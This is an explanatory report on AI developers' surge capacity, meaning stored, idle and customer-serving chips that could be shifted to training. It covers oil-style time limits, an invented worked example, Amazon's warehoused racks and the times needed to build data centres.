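# Stockpiled and Idle Compute as Surge Capacity for AI Development

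## What surge capacity is and how to put a number on it

In AI development, surge capacity is the extra computing power that a developer can start using to build models within a stated time and keep using for a stated period. This power comes from a reserve of chips that are stored in warehouses, idle between jobs, or running models for customers but could be switched to training. The size of a developer's reserve matters to its competitors. It also matters to anyone drafting an agreement to slow AI development, since a developer with a large reserve could break the agreement and accelerate before any new chips arrive.

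### Chips, units and uses

An AI chip is a processor designed to multiply and add large tables of numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A job's size is the number of FLOP it requires, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that leading developers now use widely.

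The research nonprofit Epoch AI lists the training of xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have disclosed little about newer models, so larger runs may well exist. One H100 at its peak speed would take about 8,000 years to do that much computation. A cluster of 350,000 would take a little over eight days at peak, but several weeks in practice, because real jobs run well below the rated peak. Engineers use two measures to describe this shortfall. Occupancy is the share of installed chips that have a job to run. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the useful arithmetic a training job performs, as a share of the chips' theoretical maximum.

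"Compute" means the computing power that trains, tests and runs AI models, together with the chips, buildings and electricity that supply it. Developers use chips of different ages from several makers, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

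The H100e is a rough unit because it rests on paper specifications, and Epoch AI itself calls it an imperfect proxy. According to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, while its capacity for agentic inference, the running of models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold. A fleet can therefore improve much faster at one kind of work than its H100e count would suggest. This matters for surges because many of the chips in a reserve come from a different kind of work, and 100,000 H100e of hardware that is good for serving customers may not be as good for training.

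*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of proposals to pace AI, divides a developer's compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research means training stronger models and running the experiments that find better methods, while safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. All three uses compete for the same chips. Gan's scenario assumes that half the compute goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a coarser estimate for a real company. It estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025 and about half for serving users, with a higher share for research the year before.

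Writers use "inference" and "development compute" in different ways. Here, inference means any running of a trained model. Gan uses the word for the customers' share of compute, but developers also run their own models in-house to write code and generate training data. Development compute is the compute a developer spends on building models, including experiments, data generation, training runs and evaluation. It covers capability research and the part of safety research that trains and tests the models under construction. Safety researchers' chips are a small reserve that a developer could shift to capability work. To the extent that those chips already count as development compute, the shift would not change the total. In Gan's scenario, it would raise compute for capability research by a tenth.

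### The world's stock

Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates such totals from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and for most individual chips the high end of its range is about twice the low end. It doesn't explicitly subtract retired chips, but the stock is growing so fast that older chips make up little of it.

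Chips start running some time after they are sold. If the delay is three months, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025; if it is six months, about 12 million were. On these assumptions, between 4 and 8 million H100e had been sold but were not yet running, several times what any single AI developer used. Much of that compute may have been in ordinary transit or installation.

Published growth rates measure different things. In data from January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total available capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and it tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's October 2026 figure instead covers the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter. These additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only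 reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth in total capacity has slowed towards the growth rate of quarterly additions, as expected, and the 2.6-fold rise reported in November 2026 is consistent with this. At that pace, the 20 million H100e available at the end of 2025 would become about 52 million by the end of 2026.

Electricity limits how much of the stock can run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that a total of a little over 15 million H100e would draw over 10 gigawatts for the chips alone, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Servers, cooling and buildings roughly double that draw. A developer cannot use its reserve chips this month if it has no powered data center space to put them in.

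Few of these chips belong to the companies best known for AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The ranges overlap so much that the order of the first two is uncertain. These five developers together probably had less than half of the world's working compute.

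### Two time limits, taken from oil

Oil analysts faced the same problem of definition decades ago. When a war or storm cuts off supply, how much more oil the remaining producers could pump depends on how long they have to prepare and how long they must keep it up. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes an estimate of this extra capacity for OPEC countries. EIA (2025) defines their effective capacity as the rate of production they could reach "within 90 days and sustained", using sound practices that do not damage the fields. Surplus capacity, also called spare capacity, is effective capacity minus actual production.

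Two other measures of capacity are larger than this one. Maximum sustainable capacity is what producers could in theory reach within a year, with existing installations in full use and no breakdowns. Nameplate capacity is all the capacity they have ever installed. EIA leaves nameplate capacity out of its forecasts because fields and equipment degrade, so the figure overstates the capacity that remains.

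The wording of the definition has changed over time. EIA's *OPEC spare capacity in the first quarter of 2012 at lowest level* (2012) allowed 30 days to bring the oil online and required at least 90 days of production, and EIA still used those limits in 2022. The International Energy Agency already allowed 90 days to start, as the trade publication Hart Energy pointed out in comparing the two definitions. Two competent agencies could therefore assess the same wells and publish different but correct totals, so a figure for spare capacity means little without its time limits.

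The definition for compute follows the same pattern. Let D be the compute a developer now spends on development. Its surge capacity S, for a start of t days and a duration of d days, is the additional compute it can have at work on development by day t and keep at work for d days. To find S, list the reserves (stored, idle, serving customers), multiply each by the share the developer can use within both limits, and add up. The surge ratio R then compares development compute after the surge with development compute before it:

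R = (D + S) ÷ D

The sustaining period excludes compute that a developer could free up only briefly. A developer might stop serving most of its customers for a weekend and report a very high surge capacity, but by the second week it would be in breach of contracts and losing the revenue that pays for the chips. EIA's rule against production that ruins the oil field similarly excludes output that can't be sustained.

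EIA's distinction between outages and voluntary cutbacks also applies well to compute. EIA counts an unplanned outage as a reduction in capacity, but counts a voluntary cutback as surplus because the producer can reverse it at any time. If an outage hits an idle oil field, surplus falls but output does not. Similarly, if a transformer burns out at a half-empty data centre, the developer's surge capacity shrinks but its models are still built on schedule.

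The comparison with oil has limits. EIA's surplus counts only oil that nobody is pumping, not oil that a producer could redirect from one buyer to another, whereas most of a developer's surge capacity may be compute redirected from customers to research. Idle chip time also can't be saved for next year, as oil left underground can, and the chip falls further behind newer models every month.

Surge capacity is easy to confuse with total compute owned and with planned growth. Total compute owned includes chips that no hall can power and chips whose customers cannot be cut off. Planned growth consists of chips the developer does not yet have, such as those that OpenAI expects to get for the roughly $50 billion it has committed to compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget. A company's growth forecast usually assumes that it will install its stored chips, so anyone who adds surge capacity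 to planned growth must subtract those chips from one of the two figures to avoid counting them twice.

Surge capacity differs from a compute overhang, which is compute already available that would allow a rapid gain in capability once some other limit, such as a legal ban or a missing idea, is removed. An overhang is a claim about capability, whereas surge capacity is measured by how many chips become available and when, and either can exist without the other. For example, a developer that already uses every chip for research, but whose government forbids training runs above a certain size, may have an overhang but has no surge capacity.

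### An invented developer

The developer in this worked example is invented, as are its figures. It owns 1,000,000 H100e, about as much as Meta's AI laboratory used at the end of 2025. Of these, 150,000 are stored chips, which the developer has received but not yet installed and powered (the press calls them "dark GPUs"). Another 350,000 work on development and 450,000 serve customers. The last 50,000 are installed but idle, so occupancy is 94 per cent of the 850,000 installed.

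Within seven days, the hypothetical developer can put its idle chips to work and divert a tenth of the compute that serves customers. Within 90 days, it can divert half of that compute and find power for 30,000 of the stored chips. Within a year, it can install all the stored chips while still diverting half of the compute that serves customers. Each figure assumes the developer can then sustain the surge for at least 90 days.

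| Time to start (invented case) | Idle chips | From customers | Stored chips | Surge capacity, H100e | Surge ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50,000 | 45,000 | 0 | 95,000 | 1.27 |
| 90 days | 50,000 | 225,000 | 30,000 | 305,000 | 1.87 |
| 1 year | 50,000 | 225,000 | 150,000 | 425,000 | 2.21 |

The same company on the same day has a surge capacity of 95,000 or 425,000 H100e, depending on the time limit. The main source of that capacity also changes. Idle chips make up more than half of the seven-day figure, while customers' chips make up about three quarters of the 90-day figure. Stored chips make up a tenth of the 90-day figure and supply as much as a third only over a year. An analyst who wants to improve the 90-day estimate should therefore start with the share of customers' compute that the developer could withdraw. If that share were three quarters instead of half, the 90-day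 ratio would rise from 1.87 to 2.19, nearly the one-year result, with no change in the number of stored chips.

The ratio also depends on how much compute was already in development. Suppose the hypothetical developer split its 800,000 working chips evenly between development and customers, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2025. The 90-day surge would then add 280,000 H100e to a base of 400,000, for a ratio of 1.70. A company with a huge consumer business and a modest laboratory has much more compute to surge with, at least in theory, than one that already puts most of its compute into research.

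### From a ratio to months of growth

Is 1.87 a lot? AI developers' compute grows so fast in the ordinary course of business that a ratio is hard to judge by itself. A more telling measure is the time that ordinary growth would need to produce the same increase. If compute grows by a factor g each year, then after m months it has grown by g to the power m/12. Setting that equal to the surge ratio R and solving for m gives:

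m = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

The formula uses the natural logarithm, ln, because growth compounds. With g at 3.3, the long-run rate for the world's stock since 2022, the invented developer's 90-day surge is 12 × 0.627 ÷ 1.194, or about 6.3 months.

In the formula, g should be the developer's own growth rate, and the leading developers have grown faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, and Gan's scenario also assumes a fourfold rise each year. The worldwide figure of 3.3 covers several years, including the boom of 2023, while recent growth in new capacity is closer to 2.5. The table gives all three rates.

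| Surge of the invented developer | Ratio | Months at 2.5× a year | Months at 3.3× a year | Months at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.27 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 90 days | 1.87 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 1 year | 2.21 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

A given reserve provides a longer lead when the industry grows more slowly. If growth keeps falling, the same reserve will provide a longer lead each year. Epoch AI's October figures suggest that growth will keep falling, but they don't establish it.

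These months measure growth in compute rather than AI progress, which also depends on ideas, data and staff. The research elasticity links the two. It is the percentage rise in the pace of progress for each one per cent rise in development compute. Gan assumes an elasticity of 0.5, under which the 90-day ratio of 1.87 would speed research up by about 37 per cent.

The formula also shows why a reserve matters most over short periods. Suppose the invented developer's 350,000 H100e of development compute grows 3.3-fold a year without a surge. Ordinary deliveries from suppliers then add about 8,000 H100e in seven days, against 95,000 from the surge, and about 120,000 in 90 days, against 305,000. Over a full year they add 805,000, nearly twice the 425,000 that the reserve can supply. A developer that can wait a year therefore has little need of a reserve, because its suppliers will deliver more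 than the reserve holds.

The same logic applies to oil. In the first quarter of 2012, the world's spare capacity was about 2.4 million barrels a day, less than 3 per cent of consumption, yet EIA still counted it as a buffer for the market and a source of political influence for its holders. New wells eventually produce far more, but they take too long to replace the oil lost in the month a pipeline closes.

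If ordinary growth stops, the 805,000 H100e in the comparison fall to zero, and the reserve is the only source of additional compute at any time scale. Growth could stop because of an export ban, an accident at one of the few factories that make advanced chips, or an agreement between states or companies to freeze development. People who design such agreements worry about this case. They call a party's secret or open return to forbidden capability development a breakout, and the time in which the other party can still respond before losing its position the response window. Gan cites estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier halted. If leads are that short, an advantage worth half a year of compute growth is serious, even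 after a large discount for the difference between compute and progress.

The surge ratio is undefined during a complete pause because D is then zero. The sensible fix is to divide by development compute just before the pause instead. A pause also enlarges the reserve. The hypothetical developer's 350,000 development chips would sit idle or serve customers, and the developer could reclaim them in a breakout. Including them, it could put 655,000 H100e to work within 90 days of breaking its commitment, compared with 305,000 under the ordinary surge figure.

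### Chips that might or might not count

So far the developer has owned its chips, kept them on its own premises and decided alone how to use them. Few real developers are in that position, so the definition needs a rule for compute over which several parties have some claim. The most workable rule is to credit each chip only to the party that can decide, within the time limit, what job runs on it. Crediting chips to their legal owners would be a poor substitute because many developers rent their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company that rents it out, which is right for a table of owners. Applied to surges, that method would leave OpenAI and Anthropic with almost no capacity, although they direct more than a million H100e each.

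Chips on order do not qualify under the rule because the seller can delay them or send them elsewhere. They belong under planned growth until they arrive. This exclusion is slightly artificial at the longer time limits, since a shipment due next week might well be running within 90 days. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and the first revenue from its hardware, and later that year it spoke of weeks. A careful estimate would therefore list near-term deliveries separately. Sales data can also include chips that have not yet reached the company that will use them, because Nvidia and other chipmakers record a sale when they hand chips to their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers.

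Rented cloud capacity counts for the tenant for as long as the contract runs. The lease must cover the whole sustaining period, so one with six weeks left cannot support a 90-day surge unless the tenant has the right to renew. Capacity that a developer only hopes to rent does not count, because it may not be available in a tight market. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. A large deal can still change a developer's position faster than any reserve can. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, equal to a quarter of the compute Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Those chips counted towards xAI's surge capacity before the deal and towards Anthropic's once its tenancy began, unless the contract lets xAI take them back at short notice.

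A partner's cluster is harder to classify. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that including this compute would raise OpenAI's total by around 25 per cent, with 50 per cent as an upper bound, but notes that OpenAI has no operational control over it. Because OpenAI cannot decide how the compute is used, it counts as Microsoft's reserve. It would count as OpenAI's only if the partners had agreed in advance that OpenAI could call on it.

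For Google and Meta, the unit to measure is the parent company, not its AI laboratory. Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, while Google as a whole had about 4 million in operation. Around half of that total was in its cloud business, and other chips were used for search and advertising. DeepMind cannot take over those chips, but Google's chief executive can reassign them, within the limits of customers' contracts and what shareholders will tolerate. Meta owned some 2.3 million H100e (not all of them yet running), while its AI laboratory used about a million. Estimates that compare DeepMind's allotment with OpenAI's rented fleet will understate Google's surge capacity, possibly by a wide margin.

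Chips that a government could requisition are not part of anyone's reserve in peacetime, and a developer should not get credit for them, since it has no say in whether the requisition happens. An estimate of national surge capacity should include them under the government's name. Five American companies own some 14 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, which on paper is far more than any single developer's reserve. It is unclear how much of that Washington could use, because American cloud companies also build data centres abroad, and a seized data centre still needs engineers who can make an unfamiliar cluster run someone else's training code. The legal procedure also takes time, and perhaps a court case. Requisition would therefore add close to nothing under a seven-day limit, but under a one-year limit it could add more than everything the developer owns.

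## Chips bought but not yet running

### The evidence from Microsoft and Amazon

In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that his company had AI chips it could not switch on. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* recounts that he was asked, on a podcast with Sam Altman of OpenAI, whether the industry might have too much compute within two or three years. Nadella answered that power was the bigger problem, and that a company unable to finish buildings close to a power supply may end up with unused chips, as his already had. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* quotes his explanation that he had no "warm shells to plug into", meaning data centre buildings that already have power and lack only the servers. Neither outlet gives the number of chips, their value or the length of the wait.

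In October 2026 Business Insider described internal emails from August about "Early Rack Receipt", a new procedure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Under the procedure, AWS takes ownership of finished server racks before their destination is ready for them. AWS used to take ownership once the racks had reached the data centre, according to Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese account of the article. The emails projected about $5 billion of racks in August and about $3 billion a month after that. Some AWS sites had floor space but no spare electricity, so finished racks went to intermediate warehouses. *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026), from the Argentine outlet Infobae, adds that at least one team had no clear way to move incoming racks into data centres.

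IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* reports Amazon's reply that staging finished hardware close to where it will run is "best business practice" and that it has systems to track the equipment. Amazon denied that AWS lacked an overall deployment plan but did not disclose how much equipment was idle.

The $5 billion is a forecast of receipts, not the value of a stockpile. Nobody outside Amazon knows how many of the racks arrived, how many went straight into a data centre, or how long the others waited. The value of a standing stock is the monthly inflow multiplied by the average wait in months, and the published accounts of the emails give only the inflow. At $3 billion a month, an average wait of two weeks would mean about $1.4 billion in the warehouse, and a wait of six months would mean $18 billion.

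Early Rack Receipt also changes who owns a waiting rack. If Amazon now owns waiting racks that the assembler would previously have owned, Amazon's inventory grows even though no more chips are idle. Some of the stockpile may only reflect this change of ownership.

Press accounts of both companies use the term "dark GPUs" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes). Singh (2026), in *Explained*, applies it to any purchased GPU that its owner cannot switch on or cannot fully use because of a lack of electricity, an unfinished building or a fault in the system's design. A count of dark GPUs may therefore include chips that are already installed in a data centre and drawing power, such as those held back by a bad network, as well as chips in storage.

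### Racks, chips and megawatts

Amazon's racks are GB300 NVL72s, liquid-cooled cabinets that each hold 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Each GPU performs roughly 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. A full rack needs up to 142 kilowatts, according to Nvidia's technical documentation. Prices are less certain, but Morgan Stanley estimates that the largest cloud companies pay about $4 million a rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. For *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), the investors' newsletter Data Gravity reviewed purchase orders for small quantities at just under $5 million a rack, and it expects big buyers to pay less.

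| Amazon's expected receipts | Price per rack | Racks | GPUs | H100e | Power for the racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026, $5 billion | $4 million | 1,250 | 90,000 | 225,000 | 178 MW |
| August 2026, $5 billion | $5 million | 1,000 | 72,000 | 180,000 | 142 MW |
| Each later month, $3 billion | $4 million | 750 | 54,000 | 135,000 | 107 MW |
| Each later month, $3 billion | $5 million | 600 | 43,200 | 108,000 | 85 MW |

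Receipts from August to December would total 610,000 to 765,000 H100e, at least as much compute as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. A full year of receipts at $3 billion a month would need 1.0 to 1.3 gigawatts for the racks, and more for cooling. Amazon would therefore have to open about one gigawatt-scale campus a year for this product alone.

It has come fairly close to that pace before. Its campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 500 megawatts by June 2025 and passed a gigawatt by March 2026, according to *The Race for the Warm Shell*, by Ambition Capital, another investors' newsletter. That single site added about 55 megawatts a month, compared with the 85 to 107 that the new racks require.

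AWS as a whole also installs hardware quickly. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, said in December 2026 that it was installing an AI chip every 14 seconds, which Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, calculates is more than 6,000 a day. At that rate, AWS could install a month's delivery of GB300s in seven to nine days. The comparison is loose because Garman's count presumably includes the chips that Amazon designs itself, but it suggests that the warehoused racks are waiting for power at particular sites and that AWS doesn't generally struggle to install servers.

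Estimates for the whole industry are much larger. Ed Zitron, an analyst and critic of the AI expansion, estimated in September 2026 that $200 billion to $300 billion worth of chips might be in storage or without power. At $4 million a rack, that is 9 to 13.5 million H100e. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chipmakers sold about 8 million H100e in the three months before his estimate and about 15 million in the six months before it. An ordinary delay of three to six months between sale and first use could therefore account for all of the idle chips, without any hoarding.

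### From warehouse to working cluster

A rack in a warehouse needs electricity, a building, cooling, a network, installation and testing before it can train anything. Electricity usually takes longest. According to the newsletter Ambition Capital, a developer could often get a powered site within two or three years in 2024, but by 2026 a new grid connection took four to seven years in many of the main AI markets. The newsletter's readers invest in faster construction, so its figures deserve some caution. A company can get power sooner by taking over the grid connection of an existing power plant, which Google expects to take 18 months in Texas. A company can also generate its own power. Fuel cells take 55 to 90 days to set up but cost more than grid power, and gas turbines on trailers can supply power temporarily. Large permanent turbines have waiting lists of five to six years.

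The building takes the next longest, at 18 to 36 months for a conventional concrete one. Meta put up five large aluminium-framed tents at its Prometheus campus in Ohio in about three months, and a company can also convert an old factory. A company can work on the power supply and the building at the same time, since neither depends much on the other. It can also assemble electrical and cooling equipment in a factory while builders prepare the ground, which Ambition Capital says shortens one kind of project from 88 weeks to 34.

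Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. Epoch AI uses a later date if satellite images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing. Cooling involves most of the manual labour at this stage because technicians have to weld and pressure-test pipes, though suppliers can deliver racks with the internal plumbing already done. Tuning a fast network can take several weeks.

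Testing comes last, and a company can't do much of it in advance because it is the first time the grid supply, switchgear, backup power and cooling all run together. Engineers usually run the system under an artificial load for a few days before they trust it with expensive chips. Problems can still appear afterwards. The Stargate campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, had outages lasting several days in its first winter, when power and cooling equipment failed.

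| Step | Usual time | Fast case | Can it overlap with other steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 4–7 years for a new grid connection in main markets | 55–90 days for fuel cells | Yes, with the building |
| Building | 18–36 months | About 3 months for tents | Yes, with power |
| Cooling, racks and network | About 150 days from finished roof | 19 days from first rack to training | In part, if factories assemble the equipment earlier |
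| Testing | Days to weeks | Chip tests double as load tests | Little, because everything else has to be in place |

The total time is therefore the longer of the first two rows, plus the last two. Already owning the chips removes the wait between ordering and receiving them, which Epoch AI put at about half a year for orders of tens of thousands, but shortens none of the times in these rows. The owner saves that half year (probably more in a shortage) only if the power and the building are ready first.

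### Colossus and the gigawatt sites

The best-known fast build is Colossus, the cluster xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. NVIDIA (2024) announced that it and xAI had built the 100,000-GPU cluster in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI claims on its website, quoted in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that others had told it to expect 24 months.

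xAI saved most of that time by not doing the slow steps. It leased a vacant Electrolux factory whose floor could carry heavy machines and whose land already had industrial zoning. The local utility could supply only 8 megawatts at first, so xAI brought in 35 mobile gas turbines and large batteries. The turbines drew objections, partly because the area had already exceeded federal air-quality limits for three years, as Lockwood notes in a technical profile of the cluster. And xAI did not have to wait for all of its chips, since it took some that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Elon Musk's car company, as Fortune (2024) reported. Colossus is thus a real case of a surge that drew on hardware bought for another purpose.

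The 19-day figure shows how soon a prepared hall can start work, but filling the hall takes longer. NVIDIA's announcement, which also advertises the network equipment the company sold to xAI, does not give the number of chips running when training began. That number was very likely well below 100,000.

Larger sites take longer. The gigawatt campuses in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). xAI again has the shortest time, with a target of 12 months for Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt (Quartz, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, gives under two years from empty land to operation for the largest sites. "Operation" in these figures can mean that the first building has power, with the rest of the campus following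 in phases. A good estimate for a gigawatt is therefore one to two years when things go well and three or more when they don't. The methods used at Memphis are also harder to repeat at this size, because few empty factories or rental turbine fleets are big enough.

### Why firms buy before the power arrives

Chips have been reported as both scarce and idle. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that chip production had replaced power as the tightest limit on AI compute. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. But in October, the news was about chips that lacked the electricity to run.

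The two accounts are compatible. Chips are easier to move than power, so the industry can be short of chips overall while a particular company has more than its finished sites can use. CNAS says that the tightest limit differs from company to company, and that Microsoft was still naming energy as its main concern in late 2025. It also notes that a company that expects to run short of power will order fewer chips, which counts against large stockpiles. If so, stored chips are mostly the result of delays the buyer did not foresee.

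Scarcity gives a buyer good reason to accept chips before it can run them. Nvidia allocates its best chips to customers who commit 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Ambition Capital, so buyers order long before they can be sure when a building will open. If the building is late, the buyer can store the racks, or give up its place in the queue and perhaps wait many months for another. Storage is the safer choice for a company with customers waiting. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October 2026 that AWS capacity was sold out for 2026 and largely sold out for 2027, according to The Hans India's *AWS capacity sold out for 2026, much of 2027 already booked*. He said the shortages were in data centre space, power and memory.

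While supply is fixed, racks in Amazon's warehouse are also unavailable to rivals such as Google and Microsoft. That could be a motive for hoarding, but no published account of the emails attributes it to Amazon, and it would be an expensive way to hold back competitors who also design or buy other chips. CNAS describes a more ordinary precedent from the years after the pandemic, when chip customers placed double orders to secure their supply. Manufacturers expanded in response, then found that much of the demand didn't exist.

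### What a year in the warehouse costs

Take one GB300 chip together with its share of the rack. At $4 million for 72, that is about $55,600. Large cloud companies generally write off AI servers over four to six years. Over five years in equal parts, the chip loses about $11,100 of its value each year. The whole August delivery would lose $1 billion a year, or about $83 million for every month it waited. (A company's accounts may not show this, because depreciation normally starts when equipment enters service.)

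The market may value the stored chip differently. The GB300's successor, Vera Rubin, became available at AWS in December 2026. AWS says servers with the new chips have nearly twice the training performance and 2.5 times the inference performance of the GB300 generation. Morgan Stanley expects a Vera Rubin rack to cost $7.8 million, partly because memory has become expensive. At that price, the training performance of one GB300 rack would cost about $3.9 million, and its inference performance about $3.1 million. By this measure, the stored chip has lost almost none of its value for training, but 22 per cent of its value for inference, or about $12,200.

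A chip stored for a year loses between very little and $12,000 in value. The loss can be small because shortages have recently supported the price of older hardware. CNAS cites analyses in which renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years before. If the shortage ended, stored chips would lose value much faster.

The money tied up in the chip costs another $4,400, assuming a rate of 8 per cent a year. Amazon can bear this, but its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was minus $42.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, mostly because of spending on property and equipment. Nvidia's standard support for such a system lasts three years. If that period starts at delivery, a year in a crate uses up a third of it.

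Estimates of the cost of idle GPUs often include lost revenue, which is larger than all the costs above. Ambition Capital estimates that a 100-megawatt facility with this generation of chips can earn nearly $200 million a month. That loss comes from the delay in the building or grid connection. Amazon would have lost the revenue even if the racks had stayed at the factory, so it is not a cost of buying early.

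When power arrives, owners may also install newer chips before the ones they have stored, and this becomes more likely the longer the stored chips wait. Data Gravity expects Vera Rubin racks to draw about 250 kilowatts, against roughly 140 for a GB300. Combined with AWS's performance figures, this implies that a megawatt yields around 12 per cent more training and 40 per cent more inference on the newer racks. An owner with both kinds in the warehouse and only a little power would therefore have some reason to install the newer ones first.

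### How much of a stored stock counts as surge capacity

By a given day, a developer can use only as many of its stored chips as its spare power can run. A GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rack, so each spare megawatt at the racks can run about 500 of them, or roughly 1,270 H100e. Power counts as spare only if the building also has liquid cooling and network connections, and no newly delivered chips are about to use that power.

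Stored chips add essentially no compute within seven days. Even at Colossus, with a hall ready and staff working at full speed, 19 days passed between the first rack and the first training run. A developer might install a few racks in empty positions in a running hall within a week, but not enough to change its surge ratio.

Some of the stored chips count as surge capacity within 90 days. Epoch AI assumes that a new hall starts running 150 days after its roof is on, so a hall will be running on day 90 only if its roof has already been on for two months when the surge begins. Fuel cells can just about arrive in time if the developer has a gas supply and the manufacturer has stock. The hypothetical developer can start 30,000 of its 150,000 stored H100e in this period. If the chips were all GB300s, it would need about 24 megawatts of spare power for those 30,000 H100e and about 118 megawatts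 for the whole stock. Outsiders should assume that a real company can start none of its stored chips within 90 days until there is evidence of a nearly finished hall.

Most stored chips can probably be running within a year if their owner was already building a data center for them. A hall that gets its roof within the next seven months can be running by the end of that year. An owner who hasn't started building will usually need longer, unless they find an empty factory and some turbines, as xAI did. Some of Amazon's racks may also take more than a year. Infobae reports that the company is short of plumbers and electricians in west Texas and expects to house construction workers on site for the two or three years its projects will take. Stored chips will also compete with new deliveries for space in every hall that opens.

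Keeping empty halls powered, cooled and networked ("warm shells") would change these estimates more than buying additional chips. A developer with such halls could install its stock in weeks, and much of it would then count as available at 90 days. Data Gravity puts the rent of space and power capacity for one GB300 rack at about $318,000 a year, less than half the $800,000 a year that the rack loses in value over five years. Holding 1,000 racks and the empty space for them would therefore cost about $1.1 billion a year and keep 180,000 H100e nearly ready. No company is known to do this deliberately, and it would be hard to justify commercially while customers are waiting for capacity. A government might pay for such a reserve, or a treaty that orders chips into storage might create one by accident if the halls they came from stay powered.

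A developer could also make room by removing older hardware. A GB300 rack draws about ten times as much power as a conventional one and needs liquid cooling, so an ordinary server hall would need new pipes and electrical equipment first. Halls with liquid-cooled AI chips from the previous generation would be easier to convert, but the developer would gain only the difference in performance between the new chips and the ones it removed.

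These chips may add little to an AI developer's surge capacity, because the known stockpiles belong to Microsoft and Amazon, which sell most of their capacity to others. AWS has largely sold its capacity through 2027, so its warehoused racks may already be promised to customers. Racks promised to Anthropic or OpenAI are only planned growth for that developer until its tenancy begins. Racks promised to banks and retailers will add little to anyone's model development unless Amazon breaks its contracts. There is so far no comparable public evidence that a leading AI laboratory itself controls a large stock of unpowered chips.

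## Installed chips that are idle or underused

Chips already installed in a working data centre need no new building or power supply, so a developer can start a job on an idle one within hours. Finding out how many are idle is harder. Published rates of "GPU utilisation" range from 5 to 99 per cent, largely because their publishers measure different things.

### Four measures of a busy cluster

In a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 H100s, the operator assigns 940 chips to a single training run for one week and has no job for the other 60. Occupancy that week is 94 per cent.

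The activity reading is the percentage a monitoring dashboard displays for each chip. Nvidia's most common counter gives the share of time the chip was running any program, however little of the chip the program used. Some dashboards instead record how many of the chip's processing units were active. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes a scheme for university machines in which software samples the reading every minute and counts a machine as idle if the reading stays below 5 per cent for half an hour. In the invented cluster, each assigned chip ran some program for 160 of the 168 hours, which gives a reading of 95 per cent.

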